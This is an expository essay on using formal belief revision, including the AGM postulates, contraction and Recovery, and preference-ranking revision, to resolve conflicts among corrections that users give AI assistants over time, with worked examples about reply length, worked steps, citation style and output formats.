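# Resolving conflicts among accumulated user corrections with formal belief revision

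## What user corrections are and how they conflict

Belief revision is the study of how a body of beliefs should change when new information contradicts part of it. Philosophers, logicians and database researchers studied it first, and it now has a new practical use in large language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. Someone who works with one assistant for months will tell it many times to do something differently, and sooner or later the assistant cannot follow all of these instructions. Belief revision provides exact standards for deciding which ones to give up.

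A correction is a user's instruction to the model to behave differently from now on, in all cases or in some. *TellOnce* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives "clean temporary files before finishing" as an example, and contrasts such requests with ordinary facts about a user. A statement like "My daughter's name is Ana" is true or false, but the model can only follow or break a correction. To apply logic to a correction, we restate it as a description of the behaviour the user wants, so that "keep it short" becomes "replies are short". Belief revision only requires that these descriptions can contradict each other and have logical consequences.

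Much of what users say in annoyance is not a correction in this sense. *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of real sessions with coding agents, sorts pushback into redirections of the approach, rejections of the work, and reports that something is broken. Many such messages concern only the current task. Even when a message should apply to later tasks, its scope may be unclear. In an example from *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026), a user asks for a YES or NO on whether water is wet, gets a full sentence, and complains, "I said YES or NO only." The complaint could apply to this question alone or to every yes-or-no question from now on. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Why Bother Me Again?* that people seldom state how they want an assistant to behave, and mostly show it through their reactions to what the assistant does.

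Users' changes to an assistant's memory accumulate quickly. *From Recall to Forgetting* (Uddin, Shubham and colleagues, 2026) simulated ten professionals talking to an assistant for up to three months. In the three-month version, each simulated user made about 1,170 changes to what the assistant should remember. These covered preferences, activities and goals, so they include more than corrections. Of the changes, 18% updated an earlier item and 19% deleted one, so more than a third altered something already in memory.

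### Text or weights

A system can store a correction as text in a memory that the model reads before answering, or as a change to the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output.

Text is the more common choice. At the start of each session, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, loads instruction files that the user writes and notes that the model writes from the user's corrections. In its documentation, Anthropic advises users to add an entry when they repeat a correction from the previous session. It also warns that the notes are context, not enforced settings, and that if two instructions contradict each other, "Claude may pick one arbitrarily." This includes conflicts between a personal rule and a project rule, since neither overrides the other.

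The weights route needs three terms. A base model is the trained model from which adaptation starts, the same for every user. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set of examples, which changes the weights. An adapter is a small set of added weights that developers train while the base model stays fixed. The usual kind, low-rank adaptation or LoRA, has a simple form, which *Small Is Enough* (2026) uses to give each user a personal writing style. For a table of weights W in the base model, the adapted model uses

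W′ = W + (α/r) · B · A

where A and B are two thin tables, r is their narrow dimension and α sets the strength of the change. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. With r = 8, A and B together hold 65,536, under half a percent of that, so storing one adapter per user is feasible.

The method of Kleine Buening and colleagues uses a user's response to an answer, such as a complaint, to update the model's weights. The system recomputes the probability of each word of the answer given that response. Training then lowers the probability of words that became less likely and raises the others. In an experiment with simulated users, the preference switched to its opposite after 250 interactions (from concise and casual to detailed and professional, for instance), and the model soon reversed what it had learned. In another, the model learned three compatible preferences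 in sequence and retained the earlier ones. In *WASP*, Xie, Liao and colleagues (2026) avoid separate training for each user. A second network processes each new batch of interactions and produces an updated adapter in one pass, and a learned gate controls how much of the previous state carries over.

Neither system has a list of corrections that a person could open, so an old instruction fades or persists without anyone having decided that it should. The survey *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes the trade-off in similar terms. Text units are transparent and easy to edit one at a time. Memory in the base model's own weights adds no overhead when the model runs, but changing it requires retraining, which is expensive and tends to erase older memories. Adapters fall between the two, because a developer can add, remove or replace one without changing the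 base model. However, *User as Engram* (2026) reports that writing a user's facts into a LoRA adapter also affects text unrelated to those facts.

One weakness of text is that a model can read an instruction and still not follow it. Zhou and colleagues gave six models a full list of users' rules and checked their work on later coding tasks. The models met 55.0% of the applicable requirements, up from 31.6% with no rules.

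### Kinds of conflict

Some corrections flatly contradict each other. For example, a user says "sign my emails with my first name only" and, some weeks later, "sign my emails with my full name and job title". No email can satisfy both. *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning* (2026), which concerns the rulebooks that developers write for models, defines two rules of equal authority as inconsistent if some feasible situation triggers both and no behaviour satisfies both. This definition can also be used for user corrections. It requires a feasible situation because rules can demand different things without conflicting. A message written wholly in one language, for instance, can't trigger both "answer in French when I write in French" and "answer in German when I write in German".

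**Conflict in a group but in no pair.** Suppose a user wants summaries of a weekly meeting with six agenda items, and has given three corrections over time:

- cover every agenda item;
- give each item you cover at least 50 words;
- keep the whole summary under 200 words.

Suppose a user's corrections require a summary to stay under 200 words, cover all six items, and give each item at least 50 words. Any two of these corrections are compatible. Without the length limit, six items at 50 words each make an acceptable 300-word summary. Six items fit under 200 words if each can be brief, and three items at 50 words each fit if the others can be left out. But no summary can satisfy all three corrections, and a system that compares each new correction with the old ones one at a time will miss the conflict. *Mental Model Management* (2026), a design for model memory, therefore has its conflict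 detector search for groups as well as pairs. Checking larger groups takes much more computation, since fifty corrections form 1,225 pairs but 19,600 triples, and some conflicts may involve four or more corrections.

Pairs also tell less than one might hope about what a model will do when several instructions compete. *Position, Role or Label?* (2026) shows this with a small piece of arithmetic. Take three instructions, A, B and C, each incompatible with the others, and a model whose order of preference among them varies from one occasion to the next:

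| Order of preference | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B, then C | 1/2 | 1/5 |
| B, then A, then C | 1/5 | 1/2 |
| C, then B, then A | 3/10 | 0 |
| C, then A, then B | 0 | 3/10 |

Both models follow instruction A over instruction B half the time, and follow each of them over instruction C 70% of the time. When all three instructions are present, however, model 1 follows A most often and model 2 follows B most often. No number of tests on pairs of instructions can reveal this difference.

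Two corrections can conflict when one is a general rule and the other a special case. Li and colleagues describe a user who lets an assistant act on its own in work matters but wants to confirm any message to family. Such a user might first say "send messages without asking me" and later "ask me before you write to my mother". Most people would treat the second instruction as an exception and keep the general permission for everyone else, but read literally, the two contradict each other because both cover a message to the mother. Deleting the older rule would lose the general permission, and ignoring the newer one would let the system write to the mother without asking.

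Sometimes a user has different wishes for different conditions and no general rule. *MemConflict* (Tao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who prefers coffee in the morning and milk in the evening. These preferences conflict only if the memory has lost the times of day. Such wishes are probably common. Li and colleagues simulated users modelled on television characters, and 18 of the users' 56 preferences about the assistant's conduct differed between work and private life. Keeping the condition in memory does not always help if the request doesn't make clear which condition holds. *When Personal Memory Has No Single Answer* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presents 193 such test cases, in which the sensible response is to ask or to answer conditionally.

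A user's correction may mean that her wishes have changed or that the assistant misunderstood her from the start. Suppose she tells an assistant to "keep it formal", and in June says "stop being so formal". She may have moved from a law firm to a small design studio. In that case the old instruction was right until June, and so were the letters the assistant wrote under it. Or she may have meant only letters to clients, while the assistant was also writing formally to her friends. In that case the stored rule was wrong from the first day, and so is anything the assistant inferred from it, such as a habit of dropping first names. The June message is identical in both cases. OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT* covers both, since it says users can report remembered information as "incorrect or outdated". In the theory of belief change, correcting a mistaken belief is called revision, and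 adjusting beliefs to a changed world is called update.

This kind of conflict has two complications. First, the later message may be the mistaken one. Tao and colleagues test for this with facts that cannot change, such as a birthplace. The user states the true value, a false one appears in a later session, and a good memory system keeps the original. Corrections are harder to judge because there is no independent record of what a user wants. Second, some users go back and forth. Yang and colleagues include 121 cases of people who adopt a habit, drop it and take it up again, so the most recent entry in memory may record only a passing phase.

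### Short replies and worked steps

In a small example, let s stand for "replies are short" and w for "replies show worked steps". The user first asks for s, and later for w. Each statement can hold or fail, so there are four possible ways of behaving. The last column shows a possible reply under each when the user asks for 17% of 240.

| Way of behaving | s | w | A typical reply |
|---|---|---|---|
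| s and w | yes | yes | "24 + 16.8 = 40.8" |
| s only | yes | no | "40.8" |
| w only | no | yes | a paragraph that finds 10%, then 7%, then adds them, with a reason for each step |
| neither | no | no | a long explanation of what percentages are for, with the answer at the end |

We can use this table to define the basic notions of logic. The negation of a statement s, written ¬s for "not s", is true in exactly the rows where s is false. A set of statements is consistent if they are all true in at least one row. A statement is a logical consequence of others if it is true in every row where they are all true. For example, s, w and the weaker "s or w" all follow from "s and w", written s∧w. Real sets of corrections need larger tables, and the number of rows doubles with each independent statement, so thirty statements give more than a billion rows.

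After the first two requests, only the top row is left. The user then sends a third message, which takes one of two forms.

Suppose the new request is "not short", ¬s. This directly contradicts s and leaves "w only" and "neither". Nothing in the request is a reason to drop worked steps, so one would expect the model to choose "w only". But consistency alone does not guarantee that, because "neither" also satisfies the request.

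Suppose instead the message is "you cannot do both", ¬(s∧w). That removes only the top row and leaves three. The message is compatible with s (the model can choose "s only") and with w (it can choose "w only"), and s and w were compatible with each other, but no row satisfies all three. As with the meeting summary, the conflict is in the group and not in any pair. Logic requires that something go, but doesn't determine whether it should be the short replies, the worked steps or both.

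Filling the gap requires a ranking of the four possibilities, from the one the system should assume first to the one it should fall back on last. If the order is "s and w", "w only", "s only", "neither", then "you cannot do both" rules out the first and leaves "w only" as the best remaining possibility, so the system keeps worked steps and drops short replies. If the middle two are swapped, the result is "s only". If they are tied, the system concludes that it should do exactly one of the two things, without knowing which. But after "not short", all three rankings lead to "w only". The model would be free to drop the worked steps as well only if the ranking placed "neither" at least as high as "w only".

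So the dispute over how to integrate corrections is largely a dispute over where such a ranking comes from, how it should change with each new message, and whether a system needs one at all. There are five main answers:

- Revise by the AGM postulates, a set of conditions under which the newest correction always wins and nothing else goes without need.
- Follow a rule for whole sequences, which also fixes how the ranking changes after each correction.
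- Keep every correction on a prioritised record, and work out from it what to do when two or more collide.
- Weigh corrections as evidence of what the user wants, so that a single late message can lose to a long and steady history.
- Train corrections into the weights and add the resulting changes together, in the hope that the sum behaves as the user asked.

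## The AGM theory: accept the newest correction and change as little as possible

The standard theory of belief revision is called AGM after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, who published it in 1985. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006), Alchourrón and Makinson had earlier worked together on changes in legal codes, where removing a provision has no effect if the remaining ones still imply it. A correction is more like a provision in a code than a belief about the world, so applying the theory to corrections is fairly natural.

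AGM represents everything a model has accepted as a belief set K, which contains all of its own logical consequences. This is written K = Cn(K), where Cn(A) is the set of all logical consequences of A. Such a set is infinite, so no memory could hold it. The philosopher Isaac Levi proposed reading it as what someone is committed to believing, whether or not they actually believe all of it. On this reading, a model that has accepted "replies are short" is also committed to "replies are short or funny", even if that sentence isn't in its memory.

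Three operations change a belief set. Expansion, K+p, adds p and everything that follows from K and p together, so K+p = Cn(K ∪ {p}). Contraction, K÷p, removes p. Revision, K∗p, adds p and keeps the result consistent. Expansion has only one possible outcome, but contraction and revision can have several.

### Eight demands on revision

The theory lists conditions that any rational revision should meet. The first six in the table are the basic postulates, and the last two are supplementary.

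| Postulate | In symbols | Demand on a model that takes corrections |
|---|---|---|
| Closure | K∗p = Cn(K∗p) | Stand by everything that follows from what you have accepted. |
| Success | p ∈ K∗p | Accept the newest correction. |
| Inclusion | K∗p ⊆ K+p | Adopt nothing beyond the old commitments, the new correction and their consequences. |
| Vacuity | If ¬p ∉ K, then K∗p = K+p | If the correction contradicts nothing, add it and give up nothing. |
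| Consistency | K∗p is consistent if p is | Unless the correction contradicts itself, end with commitments that you can follow together. |
| Extensionality | If p and q are logically equivalent, K∗p = K∗q | Treat two wordings of the same correction alike. |
| Superexpansion | K∗(p∧q) ⊆ (K∗p)+q | When two requests arrive together, adopt nothing beyond what you would get by revising by one and adding the other. |
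| Subexpansion | If ¬q ∉ K∗p, then (K∗p)+q ⊆ K∗(p∧q) | If the added request fits with the result of the revision, adopt nothing less either. |

Success is the most controversial of these, because it gives the newest message authority over everything earlier. The supplementary postulates rule out combinations of responses that the basic six allow. Suppose the user has asked for short replies (s) and worked steps (w), so that K = Cn({s, w}). A model might respond to "you cannot do both" by giving a long reply with steps, but respond to "not short" by dropping the steps too. Each response is compatible with the basic six postulates, but together they violate Subexpansion. "Not both, and not short" is logically equivalent to "not short", since a long reply already fails to be both. Because the model's response to "not both" is consistent with "not short", Subexpansion requires it to keep the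 steps in response to the combined message, and therefore in response to "not short" alone.

The logician Hans Rott found that, given the six basic postulates, the two supplementary ones are equivalent to a single condition, which is that K∗(p∨q) must equal K∗p, K∗q, or their intersection. For example, "not both" means the same as "not short or no worked steps". If a model keeps the steps when told "not short" and stays brief when told "no worked steps", then when told "not both" it can keep only the steps, keep only the brevity, or accept that exactly one of them applies without settling which.

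### Withdraw, then add

AGM builds revision out of contraction and expansion, by a formula known as the Levi identity:

K∗p = (K÷¬p)+p

To accept "not short", the model first withdraws "short", which leaves it neutral about length, and then adds "not short". If it added "not short" while still committed to "short", it would be committed to every statement in the language, because in classical logic everything follows from a contradiction. No later step could then recover what it had held before.

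The Harper identity, K÷p = K ∩ K∗¬p, conversely defines retraction in terms of revision. When a model retracts p, it keeps only the beliefs it holds now and would still hold after being told ¬p. If K = Cn({s, w}) and the model keeps worked steps when told "not short", retracting s leaves Cn({w}).

The Levi identity moves the difficulty into contraction. If the model must stop being committed to something, what else can it keep?

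Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson (1985), in *On the logic of theory change*, start from the largest subsets of K that do not imply p. These are the remainders of K by p, and the set of them is K⊥p. "Largest" means that putting back any missing member of K would bring p back too. For the message "not both", the Levi identity requires a contraction by s∧w, and there are three remainders:

| Remainder | What the model keeps | Result once it adds "not both" |
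|---|---|---|
| Cn({s}) | replies are short | short, no steps |
| Cn({w}) | replies show worked steps | steps, at length |
| Cn({s↔w}) | replies are short exactly when they show steps | neither |

The s↔w row belongs there because K contains s and w, and therefore also contains the statement that they are either both true or both false. Nobody asked for that statement, but a belief set has no marker for which statements were requested and which only follow from the requests. Judged by logic alone, a model that keeps s↔w, and so drops both of the things the user wanted, has given up no more than necessary.

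A selection function, written γ, then picks the best remainders, at least one of them. The model keeps what all the selected remainders have in common:

K÷p = ⋂ γ(K⊥p)

This is partial meet contraction, the main invention of the 1985 paper. Three remainders allow seven selections, and here each leads to a different result. Picking a single remainder gives one of the results in the table. Picking Cn({s}) and Cn({w}) leaves "s or w", which together with "not both" means that exactly one of the two holds. Picking Cn({s}) and Cn({s↔w}) gives "no worked steps" and leaves length open, while picking Cn({w}) and Cn({s↔w}) gives "not short" and leaves steps open. Picking all three leaves only "not both". Each of the seven results is produced by some revision operation that satisfies all eight postulates.

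### Forgetting the spelling

Full meet, the policy of always selecting every remainder, might seem the cautious choice because it favours no remainder over another. Suppose the user also gives an unrelated correction, "use British spelling" (b), so that K = Cn({s, w, b}), and then again says "not both".

K now contains w↔b, "replies show worked steps exactly when they use British spelling", because it contains w and b. One of the remainders contains both s and w↔b. It can't also contain b, because b and w↔b together imply w, and with s that gives s∧w. Full meet keeps only what all the remainders share, so it drops British spelling.

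When the new correction p contradicts K, full meet revision also discards any old commitment q that doesn't follow from p. In some situation p holds and q fails, and one of the remainders leaves exactly that situation open. The result is therefore K∗p = Cn(p). The user who pointed out a clash between brevity and worked steps would lose months of other corrections. *A Study of Belief Revision Postulates in Multi-Agent Systems (Extended Version)* (2026) extends the operation to agents with beliefs about each other's beliefs, and describes the outcome as "very drastic" there too.

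Yet full meet satisfies all eight postulates. *Belief Revision Theory* (Fouillard, Taha and colleagues, 2026) rebuilds the 1985 paper in a proof assistant so that a computer can check every step. It derives full meet as an ordinary case of selection by preference, with all remainders ranked equally. When a new correction contradicts K, Inclusion and Vacuity don't constrain the result. The supplementary postulates require only that the model make its choices coherently, which it can do even by forgetting everything.

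Maxichoice is the opposite policy. It always selects a single remainder, which keeps as much as possible but commits the model to preferences the user never expressed. In the earlier example, K = Cn({s, w}) and the user has never mentioned emoji. Because K contains w, it also contains "worked steps or emoji" and "worked steps or no emoji". A single remainder that gives up w contains one of these but not both, because together they imply w. Once the revision rules out worked steps, the remaining disjunction commits the model either to using emoji or to avoiding them. The same happens with every other question the user never raised.

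A sensible revision therefore lies somewhere between the extremes, but the postulates do not determine where. Delgrande, Peppas and Woltran note in *General Belief Revision* that the framework does not determine a unique revision function and, beyond its constraints, contains no advice on how to construct one. In *From Doyle to AGM*, Almeida and Casals (2026) similarly object, from an engineering perspective, that the theory requires a preference structure but includes little guidance on how to acquire one from users, data or experts. They add that exact revision is computationally intractable in the worst case.

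### Entrenchment, spheres and the theorems

Ranking remainders directly is awkward because people don't have views about infinite sets of sentences. Gärdenfors proposed ranking statements instead by epistemic entrenchment, meaning how useful they are in inquiry and deliberation. When statements conflict, one gives up the least entrenched first. He thought that laws of nature should generally be kept over single facts because they explain more. A ranking of user corrections might put "ask me before you send anything" well above "no exclamation marks".

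An entrenchment ordering has to satisfy five conditions:

- It is transitive.
- If q follows from p, then q is at least as entrenched as p, since losing q would mean losing p anyway.
- A conjunction is as entrenched as its weaker half.
- Statements outside K sit at the bottom.
- Only logical truths sit at the top.

When the model contracts K by a sentence p that is not a logical truth, it keeps a member q of K exactly when p∨q is more entrenched than p.

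In the example, the model contracts by s∧w. Suppose worked steps (w) are more entrenched than short replies (s), so that s∧w is exactly as entrenched as s. The test for w uses (s∧w)∨w, which is equivalent to w and ranks above s∧w, so worked steps stay. The test for s uses (s∧w)∨s, which is equivalent to s and ranks no higher than s∧w, so short replies go. British spelling stays if it ranks above short replies. If it ranks below them, whether it stays depends on the rank of "short with worked steps, or British spelling", a statement on which no user will ever have expressed a view.

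Adam Grove's version ranks situations in concentric spheres. The situations compatible with K are in the middle, and those in spheres further out are less and less like them. Revision by p uses the innermost sphere that contains any situation in which p is true. The new belief set consists of whatever holds in all the p-situations of that sphere. The ranking of the four ways of behaving, from "s and w" down to "neither", is a set of spheres of this kind.

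These constructions fit together through representation theorems, which match a list of postulates with a way of building the operation:

- Partial meet revision is exactly the class of operations that satisfy the six basic postulates.
- If the selection function also follows a transitive preference among remainders, the class shrinks to the operations that satisfy all eight.
- Revision by entrenchment and revision by spheres both coincide with that smaller class.

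Each theorem holds in both directions. A model that meets all eight postulates behaves as if it used a ranking of situations, even if its designers never gave it one and nobody could find one inside it. Any ranking that puts the situations that fit K on top also produces a model that meets the postulates, even a perverse ranking with "neither" right behind "s and w". The theorems therefore establish coherence, but they give no reason to think that a coherent model will do what its user wants. They are beyond mathematical doubt, since Fouillard and colleagues checked those of the 1985 paper by computer.

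The ranking is also specific to one particular K. Fermé and Hansson (2018), in *Criticism of the Model*, point out that AGM in its original form is a "one shot" operation. A revision produces a new belief set but no new selection function for the next message. Darwiche and Pearl later tried to fill this gap with postulates about sequences of revisions.

### What a retracted correction leaves behind

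Contraction has six basic postulates of its own. Five of them require what one would expect (the result is closed, lacks p, contains nothing new, and so on). The sixth, Recovery, has caused more argument than any other postulate in the field:

K ⊆ (K÷p)+p

Recovery prevents needless losses in contraction by requiring that if you take p out and put it back, you have all the beliefs you started with. Fermé and Hansson illustrate it with someone who feels for a latchkey in the usual pocket, doesn't find it, stops believing the key is there, and half a second later finds it after all. Finding the key restores the person's original beliefs.

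The best-known counterexample to Recovery concerns Cleopatra. Someone reads in a book that she had a son, and so believes that she had a child. The reader then learns that the book is a novel and stops believing that she had a child. Later a reliable source reports that she did have a child. Recovery then requires the reader to believe again that she had a son, though the only evidence for a son was the novel.

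We can recast this as a retracted correction. In March a user tells the model to put its sources in footnotes (f). It follows that replies cite sources (c). In April she starts a job where nobody wants references, and tells the model it no longer has to cite sources. This is a contraction by c, and the model must also give up f, because f implies c. In May she asks for sources again. Recovery restores f, so the model goes back to footnotes, although her new colleagues may prefer links in the text.

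The cause is the conditional c→f, "if replies cite sources, they do so in footnotes". K contains it because K contains f, and every remainder keeps it. A remainder X omits a member of K only if adding that member back would restore c. To omit c→f, X would have to imply (c→f)→c, which in classical logic is equivalent to c, and X by definition does not imply c. The conditional therefore remains after every partial meet contraction, so adding c again brings back f.

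Recovery causes a worse problem in a variation from the Stanford Encyclopedia, in which someone believes that a man named George is a mass murderer. She gives up the belief that he is a criminal at all, then learns that he is a shoplifter, and Recovery makes her believe again that he is a mass murderer. The same thing happens if the user asks in May for a list of links at the end of each reply. A list of links is a way of citing sources, so c returns, and c→f adds footnotes to the links she asked for.

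Not every case counts against Recovery. If the user had suspended citations only for one rushed week, she would probably be glad to see the footnotes return. Her reason for the retraction makes the difference, and a belief set doesn't record it. Makinson defended the postulate on roughly this ground. He argued that the counterexamples all assume one statement is believed only because of another, and that Recovery is acceptable for a "naked" theory without such justifications. Hansson replied that human beliefs always come with justifications, so the naked case has no convincing examples in its favour either. Glaister, another defender, held that the Cleopatra story misdescribes the request, because a reader who stops trusting the book should remove several statements at once, including "if she had a daughter, she had a son". The belief that she had a son then doesn't return. For a model's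 memory, I find Hansson's reply more persuasive, because such a memory usually records who said what and when.

The Recovery postulate is hard to replace. Several conditions that look weaker are equivalent to it given the other five postulates. Severe withdrawal, a form of contraction that does avoid Recovery, has a strange side effect. For any two statements that are not logical truths, retracting at least one of them also removes the other. If the user has asked for short replies and British spelling, either retracting the first request would remove the second, or retracting the second would remove the first. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, finding a plausible contraction for belief sets without Recovery is still an open problem. Contraction on belief bases, which contain only the statements actually given, avoids this problem.

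This problem arises only when a user retracts an instruction without replacing it. When a user replaces an instruction, say with "never cite sources", the Levi identity adds ¬c after the contraction. ¬c already implies the leftover conditional c→f, so the conditional adds nothing to the revised set.

### Do people change as little as possible?

Minimal change can also preserve too much when there is no contradiction. Fermé and Hansson describe Valentina, who is unsure whether her husband is unfaithful but believes that he loves her. When she learns that he is unfaithful, she stops believing that he loves her. Vacuity forbids this, because the two statements are logically compatible. A model faces the same problem when a user who once asked for jokes now asks for replies she can forward to clients. A defender of AGM can answer that K should already contain "replies for clients have no jokes",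 which would make the two requests contradictory, but someone would then have to supply that statement and every other one like it.

*How Do People Revise Inconsistent Beliefs?* (Vasileiou, Rago and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people change their beliefs as little as possible, in three experiments with 62, 60 and 60 crowdsourced participants. Each participant worked through nine everyday scenarios in which a general rule and a particular fact together imply something that turns out to be false. For example, sugary drinks give you energy and this drink contains sugar, but it gives you no energy. Some scenarios had a second rule, and in the hardest type the new information contradicted the consequences of both.

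In experiment 1, participants explained the conflict in their own words. In 416 of 499 classifiable answers (83%), the explanation implied changing the rule, for example because some people can't process sugar. The rest questioned the fact. In experiment 2, participants received such an explanation from a source described as trustworthy and said which statements they would keep, discard or alter. Of their 483 revisions, 413 (86%) were non-minimal. *Human-Aware Belief Revision* (2024) reports a similar experiment in which 92% of revisions were non-minimal, with an average of 1.88 changes.

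However, "non-minimal" in experiments 1 and 2 mostly meant changing a rule instead of a fact, on the grounds that rules carry more information. That agrees with Gärdenfors's idea about laws of nature, but Vasileiou and colleagues acknowledge that classical revision of belief bases treats the two options as equally valid. Their third experiment is the better test. They replaced each rule with specific instances (orange juice gives Tom energy, cola gives Tom energy, and the same for Sarah) and counted the changes:

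| Type of scenario | Changes needed | Average changes made | Revisions above the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| One rule | 1 | 2.14 | 72% |
| Two rules, one contradicted | 1 | 2.87 | 65% |
| Two rules, both contradicted | at most 2 | 3.81 | 64% |

Overall, 317 of 472 revisions (67%) changed more than consistency required. But that minimum leaves out the explanation participants had also read. If Tom's metabolism is why the orange juice didn't work, the rule about Tom and cola is in doubt too, and a careful reader has grounds for two changes. AGM could accommodate this by treating the explanation as part of the new input.

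The broader revisions don't break any postulate either. Full meet revision discards far more than any participant did and still satisfies all eight. The experiments cast doubt on the principle of minimal change rather than the postulates, and Fermé and Hansson note that Rott has denied that AGM rests on it.

The usual defence of AGM is that it is normative. Almeida and Casals distinguish theories of how rational agents should revise their beliefs from theories of how revision happens in practice, and AGM is the first kind. On this view, people's departures from AGM don't count against it, just as their mistakes in arithmetic don't count against arithmetic. This defence works well for beliefs about sugar and energy, but it is weaker for corrections, where the aim is to do what a particular person wants. If a user says "stop being so formal" because she has left her law firm, she may well expect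 the model to stop citing statutes too, and a model that keeps citing them has misunderstood her. Vasileiou and colleagues warn that strictly minimal revision may differ from what people expect of an AI system. However, none of their scenarios involved instructions, and people may be more reluctant to give up their own requests than a stranger's claims about soft drinks.

*Who is Afraid of Minimal Revision?* (Baccini, Christoff and colleagues, 2025) examines a formal objection to minimal change that doesn't depend on human habits. The paper applies the principle to the ranking itself, which the AGM postulates do not require. When new information arrives, the most plausible situations that fit it move to the top, and the rest of the order stays the same. This method can fail to find the truth even when every observation is correct.

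Their example of a failure also applies to a model that learns only from praise whether a user likes only short replies, only worked steps, or both. Praise for a short reply fits "only short" and "both" equally well, so the model must rank "only short" above "both" from the start to be able to settle on it. The same is true of "only steps". If the user likes both, praise for a short reply puts "only short" on top and praise for worked steps puts "only steps" on top, so the model alternates between them and never reaches "both". A cruder method, which deletes every hypothesis that the evidence contradicts, reaches "both" after one compliment of each kind.

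Baccini and colleagues prove that minimal revision can learn anything that is learnable if there are finitely many possibilities, the observations include negative ones (such as complaints) as well as positive ones, and the initial ranking is suitable. Not all of their results hold if some of the observations may be wrong.

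## Revising a ranking of options instead of a set of statements

Many corrections have the form "prefer this to that". Suppose a user often asks an assistant to present sales figures. Over several weeks she tells it to prefer a table to a bulleted list, a list to prose, and prose to a chart. The assistant now has a ranking (table, list, prose, chart) and uses the highest-ranked format the occasion allows. Then she writes, "I'd rather have prose than a table."

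A ranking has to be transitive, so if tables come before lists and lists before prose, tables come before prose. The new comparison, "prose over table", is compatible with either "table over list" or "list over prose" alone, but the three together form a cycle with no best option. If a user ranks ten options and then puts the tenth above the first, the cycle includes all nine comparisons between neighbours, and giving up any one of them would break it.

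One can apply the AGM postulates as they stand by writing transitivity into the logic, but the revision can end in "one or the other", as it does when short replies and worked steps are tied. An assistant that needs a complete order of formats can't use that result.

### Cutting the cycle

*An AGM Approach to Revising Preferences* (Haret and Wallner, 2021) adapts AGM to revising rankings. The old ranking, π, is a list from best to worst. The new input, o, is one or more comparisons that don't form a cycle among themselves, and the model always accepts it. The direct comparisons of π are those between neighbours. If π ranks four formats from 1 (table) to 4 (chart), these are 1>2, 2>3 and 3>4. The model assumes that the user stated the direct comparisons and that the rest, such as 1>4, only follow from them.

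The first step is to put π and o together and add everything that follows by transitivity, written (π ∪ o)⁺. Two parts of the result matter:

- The cycle-free part contains every comparison whose reverse is absent.
- The cyclic part contains the direct comparisons of π whose reverse is present.

When o is 3>1, the cycle-free part is 1>4, 2>4 and 3>4, and the cyclic part is 1>2 and 2>3. The procedure keeps the whole cycle-free part. To choose within the cyclic part it needs a further ranking, of the direct comparisons themselves, by importance. It then works down the levels of importance:

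add⁰ = (o ∪ cycle-free part)⁺

addⁱ = (addⁱ⁻¹ ∪ cyclic comparisons on level i)⁺ if this has no cycle, and otherwise addⁱ⁻¹

In Haret and Wallner's example, 1>2 is the most important comparison, and 2>3 and 3>4 tie for second place.

| Step | What the procedure tries to add | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3>1 and the cycle-free part | 3 above 1, and all three above 4 |
| 1 | 1>2 | 3, 1, 2, 4 |
| 2 | 2>3 | no change, because 3 is already above 2 |

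The final ranking is 3, 1, 2, 4 (prose, table, list, chart). If 2>3 had been the most important, the ranking would have been list, prose, table, chart. If 1>2 and 2>3 had tied, the procedure would have tried to add both at once, found a cycle and added neither, so the position of lists would have been undecided.

With a single new comparison and no ties, revision amounts to taking the stretch of the old ranking from one option to the other, cutting it at its least important link, and swapping the two pieces.

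### Four postulates and a condition

Haret and Wallner write π▷o for the revised ranking and require four things of it:

| Postulate | Demand | AGM counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| P1 | π▷o = (o ∪ δ)⁺ for some set δ of direct comparisons of π, and it has no cycle | Closure, Success, Inclusion, Consistency |
| P2 | π▷o contains the cycle-free part | Vacuity |
| P3 | π▷(o₁ ∪ o₂)⁺ ⊆ ((π▷o₁) ∪ o₂)⁺ | Superexpansion |
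| P4 | If ((π▷o₁) ∪ o₂)⁺ has no cycle, it is contained in π▷(o₁ ∪ o₂)⁺ | Subexpansion |

P1 prevents the model from adding preferences that the user's statements don't imply. For example, when 3>1 arrives, the model can't also adopt 3>2 unless something the user said implies it. Read literally, though, P1 excludes even the worked example, because the final ranking contains 2>4. That preference used to follow from 2>3 and 3>4, but 2>3 has been removed. P1 therefore has to allow the cycle-free part too.

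P3 and P4 require the choices to reflect one stable order of importance, but they can fail for a reason that has no equivalent in ordinary belief revision. Suppose the direct comparisons, from most to least important, are 1>2, 2>3 and 3>4. If the user says "charts over tables" (4>1), the procedure keeps the first two and drops the third, which gives the ranking 4, 1, 2, 3. If she says "charts over tables, and prose over tables too" (4>1 and 3>1), the procedure can't keep both 1>2 and 2>3. It drops 2>3, which allows it to keep 3>4, the least important comparison. The result is 3, 4, 1, 2, which violates P3.

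Haret and Wallner conclude that P3 and P4 should apply only when o₁ and o₂ are coordinated. They are coordinated when any set of cyclic comparisons that could join o₁ can also join o₁ and o₂ together, ignoring comparisons that the new input decides directly. Their representation theorem has the same form as AGM's. For coordinated inputs, the procedure satisfies P1 to P4 under any importance ranking, and every operation that satisfies P1 to P4 is the procedure under some importance ranking.

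### A second correction

The procedure requires a complete ranking as input, but it can return an incomplete one when there are ties. If it does, it cannot apply the next correction to that ranking.

Choosing the complete ranking closest to the old one also fails, as Haret and Wallner showed a year later in *An Axiomatic Approach to Revising Preferences*. In their example, a streaming service ranks an arthouse film (a) above a biopic (b) above a comedy (c), until the user reports liking the comedy better than the arthouse film. If distance is the number of reversed pairs, the rankings c, a, b and b, c, a are both at distance 2 from the old one, and c, b, a is at distance 3. The revision should allow only the first two, but no list of comparisons can express that, because the only comparison they share is c > a, which c, b, a also satisfies. Haret and Wallner prove that the same problem arises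 for every distance measure that meets four mild conditions.

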